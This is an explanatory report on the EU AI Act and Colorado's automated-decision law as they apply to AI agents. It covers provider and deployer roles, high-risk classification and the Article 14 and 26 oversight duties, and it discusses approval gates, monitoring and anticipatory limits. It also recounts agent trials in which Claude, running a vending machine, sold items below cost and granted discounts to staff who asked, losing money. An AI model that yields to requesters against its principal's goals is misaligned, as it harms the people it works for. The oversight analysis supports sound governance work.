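# Human oversight and monitoring duties of organisations that use AI agents

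## AI agents, deployers and the idea of human oversight

Human oversight means putting an automated system under the control of people who understand what it does, notice when it goes wrong and can correct or stop it. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act, a 2024 regulation, will make this a legal duty for organisations that use AI in sensitive fields such as hiring, schooling and credit. From January 2027, Colorado will instead let people ask for a human to reconsider a decision if they lose or are denied a job, loan or home because of an automated assessment.

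Both laws are easiest to apply to software that produces a score or a recommendation for someone to act on. Companies now also use AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, and it is much less clear what a person in charge of an agent can do.

### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking a series of actions with limited human input. For example, a retailer might use one to hire shop staff. A manager gives it the goal of filling six posts in a new branch, with interviews scheduled by the end of the month, and sets conditions on pay and working hours. The agent breaks the goal into smaller jobs: collecting the applications, comparing them with the posts, writing to promising candidates and booking interviews.

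It carries out those jobs through tool calls, which are single actions that use outside software, such as sending a message, changing a record or making a payment. The recruitment agent retrieves two hundred CVs from the applicant database, reads them, picks thirty people and writes to them. Several reply that they can only come in the evening, so the agent checks the branch managers' calendars, finds no free evenings and proposes video interviews instead. Each result shapes the next call, and nobody set the exact sequence in advance. At the end the manager has a full interview diary, or some kind of failure, and can look back over what happened. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) divides such a run into phases of specification, action and inspection.

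A program that only sorts CVs gives a recruiter a ranked list, which the recruiter can question before anything happens to an applicant. An agent that also writes to applicants offers no such chance unless somebody builds one in, so an early mistake can carry through to later steps. If the agent misreads the working hours at the start, the error is already in thirty letters by the time a candidate complains.

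*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the AI Act, opens with a case in which the damage built up gradually. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office, with instructions to stock what people wanted, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted the stock to employees' tastes. But it also kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. Anthropic later repeated the trial with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved considerably. The same system, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. These trials involved small sums and do not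 establish a failure rate for agents in general. A clerk checking any one sale might well have approved it, since shops often give discounts, but the loss came from many such sales together.

The AI Act covers any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents meet this definition, though that alone does not place them in the "high-risk" category, which carries the Act's strictest duties.

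### Provider and deployer

The retailer in the example bought its recruitment agent from a software company, and the AI Act gives the two firms different names and duties. Article 3 contains the definitions, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with this year's changes. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for a personal, non-professional purpose. The software company is therefore the provider and the retailer is the deployer, while a shopper who has an agent book a holiday is neither.

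A firm's role depends on what it does, and one firm can be both provider and deployer. If the retailer had commissioned the agent from a contractor and put it into service under its own name, it would be both.

The Act requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use, which explain the system's intended purpose and proper use. For most deployers, this document is the main source of knowledge about a system they cannot inspect. Agents often also involve a third firm, which trained the general-purpose model the agent runs on, and the deployer may never deal with that firm. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in knowledge between model makers, system providers and deployers. This matters for oversight because the deployer, who knows least about the system, has to assign a person to oversee it.

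Recruitment is also a useful example because the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs among the high-risk uses. An agent that screens applicants is therefore used in a field that lawmakers singled out.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also uses the term "deployer", for any person doing business in the state who deploys a covered system, and calls the other party the developer. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), defined as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output "used to make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. An "action" about a consumer can also count as a consequential decision, which suits agents fairly well. The bill excludes routine scheduling and customer-service triage. It would probably cover an agent that chooses whom to interview but not one that only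 books interviews.

### Where the overseer can stand

The overseer is the natural person to whom a deployer assigns oversight. This person can take three positions towards a running agent, which differ in when the person influences the agent.

An overseer can approve each action before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human in the loop. In the retailer's case, the agent would draft every letter and booking, and a recruiter would release them one at a time. The point at which the agent must wait for consent is called an approval gate.

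An overseer can instead watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, which engineers call being on the loop. The recruiter follows the agent's activity on a screen, or reads summaries of it, and can halt the run. The agent does not wait for approval, so the letters go out even if the recruiter is away.

The remaining position is to set limits before the agent starts. The retailer decides that the agent may book interviews but never reject anyone, may write only to people who have applied, and must hand over to a recruiter any application that mentions a disability. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight; other researchers have written of a human "over" the loop. In Baum and colleagues' account, the person in charge gives the agent a structured set of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions. An escalation condition is a trigger, such as a tripwire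 or a threshold of uncertainty, for passing a case to a person. After the run, the person in charge reads the system's logs and justifications and revises the rules for the next run.

Part of the idea of human oversight comes from Thomas Sheridan's studies of how people supervise automated machinery. Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Monitoring is the hardest to keep up, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. The more a firm automates a process, the less its staff can watch without losing the benefit of automation. The useful work therefore shifts to planning and teaching before the run and learning after it.

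A company does something similar when it delegates to an employee. The manager sets goals and limits, lets the employee do the work and reviews the results. But a new employee also learns a great deal that nobody writes down, and a manager can ask whether she sees why a rule matters. An agent has not had this professional training, and discussing a rule with it does not guarantee that its behaviour will change. The deployer therefore has to spell out whatever it cares about in a form that the agent can follow and the overseer can later check.

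Baum and colleagues present anticipatory oversight as a complement to watching and stepping in, since the escalation conditions determine when a person gets involved during a run. They also argue that it is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight, but no court has ruled on this interpretation. Their paper is philosophical and reports no trial of the method. The retailer example shows one weakness. If nobody at the retailer thought of CV gaps caused by parental leave, no rule will cover them, and the agent will treat them in a way nobody chose. The paper also discusses the objection that rules written in advance may give an illusion of control.

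A deployer can combine the positions. The retailer might set limits on everything the agent does, have a recruiter approve every rejection, and let the agent send interview reminders while someone monitors them lightly.

### Machine speed

The choice among these positions matters more because agents act quickly. "Machine speed" loosely means a pace of action too fast for a person to properly consider each step before the next one happens. Baum and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary agent that looks after a research leader's correspondence and handles "dozens of items per hour". At three dozen an hour, a person checking every item would have 100 seconds for each and no time for anything else. In those 100 seconds she would have to read the incoming message and the reply, and remember what she had promised that correspondent last month.

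The figure is an illustration, not a measurement. It describes a single agent working at a pace that is slow for software. An overseer with ten such agents would have ten seconds per item, and less for each action if an item takes several tool calls.

Approving everything at this pace would turn the agent back into a drafting tool, and the retailer would lose most of the benefit it paid for. Checking only the overall pattern keeps that benefit, but the pattern may become visible only after the harm is done, as happened with the metal cubes.

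### When the duties apply

None of the duties in the table was in force at the end of November 2026, and legislators had already moved all of their dates.

| Law | What it covers | Earlier date | Date now |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Listed uses (Annex III), among them recruitment, education, essential services and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Regulated products and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
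| Colorado ADMT Act (Senate Bill 26-189) | Automated systems that materially influence consequential decisions, for example on jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026, under the law it replaced | 1 January 2027 |

The European dates come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to the regulation's recitals, the delay arose because the technical standards that providers need and the national authorities that will supervise them were late. An unofficial reference page, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the postponement as 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the old date for both groups, but the recitals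 give each group a different original date.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The retailer that installs its recruitment agent in 2026 could therefore still be outside the high-risk rules in 2028 if the product stays the same. But suppliers of agents tend to replace the underlying model often, so much will depend on whether a regulator treats such a replacement as a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

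Data protection law still applies to the personal data that an agent handles, despite the European postponement. Article 4 of the AI Act, on the AI literacy of staff, also still applies, but the amending regulation softened it. Deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and must now take measures to support it.

Colorado's position is less settled. The state passed the country's first comprehensive AI statute in 2024, and industry objected to it from the start. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026), xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued on constitutional grounds on 9 April 2026, and the US Department of Justice filed a complaint on 24 April. Three days later, a federal magistrate judge approved an arrangement between xAI and the state that paused enforcement. The governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. It dropped the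 old law's requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments but kept narrower versions of consumer notices and the right to ask for human review.

Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the governor's working group as moving Colorado closer to California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which are based on the California Consumer Privacy Act. A deployer active in both states has to account for two sets of rules.

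The hold on enforcement also applies to the new law. The order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), bars the Attorney General from acting on alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. As worded, the order prevents the Attorney General from acting on conduct during the waiting period even after that period ends.

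Law firms differ on when xAI must make that request. Davis Wright Tremaine counted 28 days from the new statute, which gave 11 June 2026. Squire Patton Boggs and Mondaq count from the final adoption of the rules that implement it. Their reading seems better, because the phrase that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes has a gap where the other accounts mention rulemaking. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), dated 27 November, also counts from final adoption and reports that the state had adopted its final rules the week before, which would put xAI's deadline in the second half of December. The firm adds that xAI may not file at all.

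The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page still gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date, and Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) advises companies to treat it as the compliance date. If xAI files in December, deployers will very likely owe their duties from 1 January while the Attorney General waits for the court.

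## Which AI agents the EU duties cover

The AI Act's duties to assign an overseer and monitor operation apply only to high-risk systems. A firm whose agent is not high-risk has neither duty, even if the agent acts every second and no one on staff can follow what it does.

A system can be high-risk under Article 6(1) or Article 6(2). Article 6(1) covers systems that are products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, or safety components of such products, if the product must pass a conformity assessment by an outside body. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. Article 6(1) will almost never apply to an agent that does office work, so such an agent is high-risk only if Annex III covers its use.

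### The listed uses

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under Annex III only if its use is on the short list for that area. The employment list, for example, includes recruiting or selecting people and several ways of managing them, including decisions on promotion or dismissal. It does not include software that matches staff to free desks.

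Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026), a system's intended purpose alone decides whether it falls under Annex III. The provider sets that purpose in its instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation, and must assess it before the system goes on the market.

The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act. They are also unfinished. The Commission first set a deadline of 23 June for comments, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), and the European Commission's help desk for the Act later gave 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) put the target for adoption at the end of the year. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), dated 12 November, still refers to draft guidance, and the Commission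 does not seem to have published a final version by the start of December. Its positions may therefore still change.

The European Commission holds that human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls under Annex III, because it does not change what the system is for. The retailer's recruitment agent from the earlier example would still be high-risk if a recruiter approved every letter it wrote. The draft also treats a tool that gives recruiters a "top 5" of candidates as high-risk, even though they can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. In another example, a system checks applicants' backgrounds and a caseworker formally reviews the files, but applicants with a bad score may drop out before the caseworker opens their files.

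A rule that let providers use human oversight to show that a system is not high-risk would be circular, because the Act requires that oversight when a system is high-risk.

Agents are also harder to classify because providers often sell them for general office work. The European Commission proposes to determine a system's intended purpose from everything the provider publishes. If those materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose would include those uses. Excluding them only in the terms of service would not be enough. A provider that forbids recruitment uses in its terms but shows the agent sorting CVs in a sales video would still be offering a high-risk system.

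Read literally, the passage would make a general office agent high-risk for every customer if its supplier never ruled out recruitment, because the Act classifies systems. Even a customer that only used the agent to tidy spreadsheets would owe a deployer's duties. The Commission probably does not want this. The passage also stretches the Act's definition of intended purpose, which starts from the use the provider intends and treats foreseeable misuse separately.

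### The Article 6(3) exemption

A provider can exempt a system that falls under Annex III if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates. A system that labels documents as more or less useful goes beyond this.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete. A writing assistant may polish a manager's promotion report, for example, but not change the rating.
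- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim. Recommending an outcome for the claimant would be too much.

The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. They are also exhaustive, so a provider cannot claim the exemption by arguing more generally that its system is harmless. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like people's performance at work, reliability or behaviour.

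The provider makes this assessment itself. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database, where a prospective deployer can look it up. Market surveillance authorities can re-examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

All four conditions suit software with a fixed job better than they suit agents. A provider can safely promise that a document sorter will only sort documents. An agent chooses its own next step, so a similar promise is only as reliable as the limits on the agent's tools. An agent that can access the calendar but not the applicant database is a much better candidate for exemption than one that can access both and is limited only by its instructions.

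Splitting the work among several agents does not by itself secure the exemption either. If one agent extracts details from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third writes to candidates, the first might qualify as procedural on its own. But the Commission would assess the three as a single system, because together they influence who gets an interview. A component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence how anyone examines an individual case.

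The draft is inconsistent about how far this goes. The main passage covers linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose. A later passage, read on its own, would deny the exemption to any system in an interconnected agentic set-up, and it refers back to a paragraph on an unrelated subject. The summary on Mondaq (2026) uses the narrower version. That seems right, since under the broader version an exempt interview scheduler would become high-risk merely by running alongside an agent that books rooms.

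### When a deployer becomes a provider

The retailer is only the deployer of its recruitment agent, but Article 25(1) lists three ways it could take on a provider's obligations. It could put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. It could substantially modify such a system in a way that leaves it high-risk. Or it could change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

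Changing the purpose is the easiest of these to do by accident. Say the retailer subscribes to a general-purpose assistant whose supplier has clearly excluded its use for recruitment. A personnel manager writes a page of instructions, connects the assistant to the applicant database and has it sift CVs. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation that developed little or nothing itself can become a provider by creating an agent to sift CVs or manage performance, or by using an ordinary generative AI tool for a high-risk purpose. The European Commission has yet to explain when such a change makes an organisation a provider, and is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

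A deployer that becomes a provider takes on many more duties. It must assess and reduce the risks of the particular product and write detailed technical documentation. Before putting the system into service, it must assess conformity or have an outside body do so, declare the result, affix the CE mark and register the system. It must also build in the means of oversight, which a deployer normally gets from its supplier. Data Protection Report warns that this work is harder after development, which may have taken the personnel manager only an afternoon.

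Technical standards would make compliance easier to show, because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. But only one, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026).

The retailer's role may also depend on the purposes stated in the supplier's documents. If the supplier excluded recruitment, the retailer changes the assistant's purpose by using it to recruit and becomes the provider. If the supplier sold the assistant as fit for any task, the Commission would treat it as high-risk from the start. The rule on changed purposes covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so the retailer might remain a deployer unless its additions amounted to a substantial modification. A customer should therefore check which uses the supplier has excluded before connecting a general-purpose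 agent to personnel records.

### Four agents

The table applies these rules to four agents, assuming the supplier has clearly limited each agent to its job. Ranking and interview scheduling are among the draft's examples. The other two results follow from its general reasoning.

| Agent | Nearest use in Annex III | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Recruitment and selection | High-risk |
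| Schedules interviews | Recruitment and selection | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Writes and ships code | Safety components of critical digital infrastructure | Normally outside |
| Issues refunds for a shop | Public benefits; credit scoring | Outside |

The ranking agent is clearly high-risk because it evaluates candidates. The European Commission considers it enough that the evaluation appreciably influences the hiring decision, even if the agent does not make that decision. Recruitment begins before anybody applies, so an agent that searches professional networks for suitable people and draws up a shortlist is also high-risk. None of the four conditions for an exemption fits, and a ranking based on people's skills and past performance is very likely to be profiling, which rules one out.

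The scheduling agent is also used in recruitment, but it only handles logistics. In the Commission's example, the system compares calendars, proposes times, sends reminders and passes on requests such as sign language interpretation. Its provider must still document the exemption and register the system. The agent could lose the exemption if it started to affect who gets an interview. If the retailer's agent had dropped the candidates who could come only in the evening, it would have been selecting among applicants.

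Annex III does not list software development. The closest entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud services and data centres. Under the Commission's narrow reading, the component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and a member state must have formally identified the operator as critical. A fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre qualifies, while systems that handle trouble tickets, optimise a network or serve only cybersecurity do not. An agent that releases new code to a shop's website or updates a bank's mobile app falls well outside this entry.

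A firm could still become a provider of somebody else's high-risk system under the Act, such as a CV-ranking system, if it lets a coding agent rewrite part of it, because the change may be a substantial modification. If the agent also scored the firm's programmers on their output, it would fall under the employment heading because it would be evaluating workers' performance.

Annex III covers some systems that move money, as the refund agent does. A system that a public authority uses to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits is high-risk, which would include an agent that recovers overpaid housing benefit. A system that evaluates people's creditworthiness is also high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. The refund agent does neither when it refunds a shop's customer for a faulty kettle. Rating customers on how often they return goods would not change this,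 because profiling only prevents systems already on the list from being exempted.

The duty to appoint an overseer does not depend on an agent's speed or autonomy. The Act would not require the coding agent's deployer to appoint one even if the agent released a hundred changes an hour without anyone looking at them, but a recruiter who runs a ranking tool once a month must appoint one.

### Whether this leaves a gap

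There is a good argument that Annex III of the EU AI Act is too narrow for AI agents. It mostly concerns judgements about people, such as whether to hire them, lend to them or admit them to a country. Agents can also do harm through actions that judge nobody, like deleting records, paying the wrong account or taking a service offline. The agent that sold metal cubes below cost in Anthropic's office would be outside the list. The critical infrastructure heading does little to fill this gap, because the European Commission does not count a component as a safety component if it serves only to prevent non-physical harm. The duty to appoint an overseer therefore does not apply in some of the cases where an agent acts fastest.

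The reply is that the list of high-risk uses was kept short to spare most systems an unnecessary burden, and that the AI Act was never meant to work alone. The Act leaves in place EU law on data protection, consumer protection and product safety. The Commission also reminds firms that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Platform Work Directive may apply to systems outside the high-risk category. A customer entitled to a refund keeps that right whatever the agent decides, and the GDPR has its own rules on automated decisions that seriously affect people. In finance, firms that trade by algorithm already have to follow rules that require specific controls.

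The AI Act also covers the refund agent in a small way. Since August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) observes of the Act's disclosure rules that a label gives people no guidance on what to do if the content is wrong. Nor does telling a customer that software refused her refund assure her that anyone is monitoring it.

The other laws likewise give a firm reasons to supervise its agents, because it may have to pay for the results, but outside particular sectors they seldom require a competent person with the power to stop a system. The lack of such a requirement may not matter much when a coding agent breaks the firm's own website, since the firm bears most of the loss, but it matters more when the agent takes down a service that thousands of customers rely on and no personal data is involved. There is therefore a gap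 in oversight duties, though it is smaller than the text of the AI Act alone would suggest.

The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it without new legislation, but Article 7 limits these additions to the eight existing areas. A general duty to oversee agents that write code or issue refunds would need an amendment by the European Parliament and the Council.

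## Assigning a competent overseer under the EU AI Act

For a high-risk system, the AI Act divides human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose those people and give them what they need. This year's amending regulation postponed both articles without changing their wording.

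### The four requirements in Article 26(2)

Article 26(2) requires an overseer to be a natural person with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and requires the deployer to provide the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act defines none of these four terms, and no court has interpreted them, since the duty does not apply yet.

A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company or other legal entity. The retailer in the earlier examples therefore cannot comply by naming its personnel department as overseer, or by having a second AI agent watch the recruitment agent. A second agent can help, but a human must be the overseer. The Act does not fix how many overseers a system needs, or how many systems one person may oversee.

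The Act requires an overseer to have the "necessary" competence but does not say what it must be necessary for. The best answer is in Article 14(4), which lists five things that providers must enable overseers to do, from understanding the system's limits to stopping it. On that reading, an overseer has the necessary competence if she can do all five with the particular system, in the setting where the firm uses it.

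Competence covers both the work and the software. The overseer of a recruitment agent must know what a good application looks like, which grounds for rejecting someone are unlawful, how the agent arrives at a shortlist and where it tends to go wrong. A data scientist who has never hired anyone would lack the knowledge of hiring, and many recruiters would lack the knowledge of the agent.

The Act lists training separately from competence, so experience alone does not meet the requirement. A recruiter with twenty years in the job still needs instruction in the agent's controls and known faults, and a certificate is not enough if she cannot do the work.

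**Authority** is the overseer's power within the firm to act on what she sees. If she must ask the regional sales director before pausing the agent, and he wants the posts filled by the end of the month, she can raise concerns but cannot really oversee the agent. Authority also depends on account permissions. If her login lets her read the agent's activity but not halt it, she lacks authority even if her job description grants it.

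**Support** from the firm must continue after it has chosen and trained an overseer. She needs enough time, access to the agent's records, a technical colleague who answers her questions and a deputy for when she is away. The Act sets no minimum number of hours. A firm that gives someone ten agents to oversee on top of a full-time job is probably in breach, but a regulator would have to argue the point from the circumstances.

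### What the provider must build

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text, consolidated to 27 July 2026. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. It is not meant to protect the deployer from financial losses, such as those a shop would make if its agent sold metal cubes below cost.

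Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a provider should do more for an agent that writes to applicants than for one that only ranks them. The provider can build a measure into the system, where technically feasible, or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, it could design the software to hold every rejection letter until a recruiter releases it, or specify that a second recruiter at the deployer reads a sample of the rejections each week.

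Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the whole list, and providers will probably rely on that qualification.

The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that she can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance. She must also be able to interpret its output correctly. A ranking program outputs a list of names with scores, while an agent's output also includes the letters it sent and the bookings it made. She may have to work out why one step led to the next.

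The provision on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, is weaker than its reputation suggests. The provider must enable overseers "to remain aware" of this tendency, particularly where the system recommends something for a person to decide. Overseers can be aware of the bias and still fail to resist it, and a provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough.

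The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Disregarding a ranking is easy, but reversing a rejection letter that the agent sent an hour ago means writing to the applicant again, and she may have accepted another job by then. Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene, or to stop the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) doubt that agents always have a safe state to return to.

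Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the whole list for assuming that overseers can follow a system's behaviour in real time. They add that a provider may know too little about a bought-in model to explain the agent's behaviour. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) partly addresses this second problem. Under its wording of Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The exception for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. A small software company may still struggle to get much information or access from a large model developer, but it can now cite Article 25(4) when asking.

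The same regulation allows lighter requirements for some products. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where sectoral safety law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements there, including Articles 13 and 14. This could affect an AI safety component in a lift, for example. It cannot affect the recruitment agent, which is high-risk because of Annex III, and it does not change the deployer's duties in Article 26.

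### The two-person check

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a company's cameras match a visitor's face to a list of barred people, at least two members of staff must each check the match before anyone turns him away. The word "separately" suggests that the second person must examine the images herself rather than countersign a colleague's conclusion.

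The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do great harm in these fields, so the exception removes much of the protection.

This is the only rule in Article 14 that sets a number of people and requires their approval before anyone acts. For every other high-risk system, including one that rejects job applicants, the Act lets the provider and deployer decide whether a person approves each action, monitors the system as it runs or sets limits beforehand.

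### Whether deployers must carry out the provider's measures

Article 13(3)(d), on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires the provider to include the human oversight measures from Article 14 in the instructions for use. Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to those instructions. If the supplier's instructions require a recruiter to confirm every rejection, it seems the retailer must have a recruiter do so.

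Gardhouse and colleagues dispute this. They accept that providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but conclude that deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice". They consider the duty to follow instructions too general to clearly cover setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They read the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as requiring deployers only to observe the system passively and suspend its use when risks arise. On this reading, deployers' only explicit oversight duty is to assign competent people.

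Suppose the retailer stops requiring confirmation of rejections because doing so slows down hiring. On Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, the retailer has probably done nothing wrong so long as its overseer is competent and properly supported, but on the other reading it has breached Article 26(1).

The text supports the second reading. Article 13(3)(d) makes the oversight measures a compulsory part of the instructions, and Article 26(1) contains no exception for these measures, even complicated ones. Article 26(1) also refers to Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". It would be odd to protect this freedom if the deployer could leave the measures out. Gardhouse and colleagues cite Article 26(3) only for the requirement of competent staff and do not discuss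 the quoted words.

The two-person check supports the same conclusion. The oversight measures must ensure that the deployer does not act on an unverified match. A provider could do this in software by requiring two logins. If it relies on a written instruction instead, the instruction can ensure this only if the deployer has to follow it.

The fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must prepare before first use, also gives some support to the idea that deployers must implement the oversight measures. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, the assessment has to cover the human oversight measures implemented in accordance with the instructions for use, which presupposes that deployers implement them. The retailer would not have to prepare one, because the requirement leaves out private employment systems, as Gardhouse and Oueslati note. In a guide on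 human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency also takes the view that the provider supplies the measures and the deployer must put them into practice (AESIA, 2025).

Gardhouse and colleagues' reading has some basis. Article 26(3) is a saving clause, which limits other duties rather than creating one, and no sentence in the Act plainly tells deployers to implement the provider's measures. The word "appropriate" also leaves the deployer some room to adapt what the provider wrote. But Article 26(1) already creates the duty, so paragraph 3 does not have to. A deployer that ignored the oversight chapter of its instructions would take a considerable legal risk, though only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

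Their underlying worry still holds, because the deployer's duty is only as demanding as the supplier's instructions, as Gardhouse and colleagues themselves note about the monitoring duty. A supplier that sells its agent as a way to save labour has little commercial reason to prescribe laborious checks. If its instructions only recommend "regular human review", the retailer can follow them with little effort. A regulator could still pursue the supplier, because Article 14 requires measures that match the risk. The retailer would also still need a competent overseer with enough time.

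A supplier could also go too far in the other direction and, to protect itself, require a person to review every action the agent takes, while its sales staff promise that the agent works through the night. A retailer that relied on that promise and ran the agent overnight without a reviewer would be in breach. Deployers should read the oversight chapter before they buy, and ask the supplier how many hours a week it expects the oversight measures to take.

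### Standards, guidelines and AI literacy

Little official material yet explains these requirements in detail. The most important document will be the draft European standard prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Nannini, Smith and colleagues report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026 and had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The European standards bodies aimed to complete the outstanding standards in the last quarter of 2026, and had allowed themselves to publish some of the most delayed ones directly after a positive enquiry vote.

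Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard implementing Article 14 will have to address systems that act over many steps without a person involved. They infer this from the Act, and the finished standard may cover agents only briefly. Gardhouse and Oueslati put the same issue first among those they want the standard to address. The standard also implements only Articles 12 to 14, which bind providers, so it may describe a good oversight screen in detail without explaining how a retailer can tell whether the person using the screen is competent.

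Commission guidelines are more likely to do that. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* announced eleven sets of guidance for 2026, including one on the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems and another on the requirements for those systems. Neither seems to have appeared, even in draft, unlike the guidelines on classification.

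For now, the Spanish guide is the most concrete official text. AESIA wrote it with companies and experts from Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms try out the rules under supervision. It is not binding, it dates from December 2025 and it will need updating for the amended Act. It recommends several things that a deployer could adopt now:

- a training plan that covers the system, its controls and the firm's own procedures, followed by an assessment of whether people have absorbed it;
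- a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong results in a test environment to see whether overseers notice;
- a document that states how much autonomy the system has in the deployer's use, and a procedure to go with it;
- a way to deactivate the system immediately, together with a plan for continuing the work without it.

One of its examples is a system that proposes how much aid a poor family should receive. In forced-error mode, it might propose a sum that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to spot this and enter the right one. This tests whether the official actually resists the system's suggestion, which Article 14 does not strictly require. However, the provider has to supply the mode and must confine it to testing, because an error planted in live use could give a real family the wrong amount.

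AESIA also generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many actions. It is wary of letting the system act and allowing a person to reverse the action afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. AESIA calls this arrangement "on the loop", a term that usually also covers stepping in during a run. Its two worked examples are the aid system and an insulin pump whose doses a doctor approves. Both produce one proposal at a time for someone to consider. Validating each action is much harder with an agent that makes dozens of tool calls for each applicant, and the guide does not explain how to do it.

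Article 4 matters less to overseers than its scope suggests. It covers every AI system, high-risk or not, but under the softened text firms do not have to guarantee any particular level of AI literacy in any individual. The reason given in the recitals is that a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and burdened smaller ones in particular.

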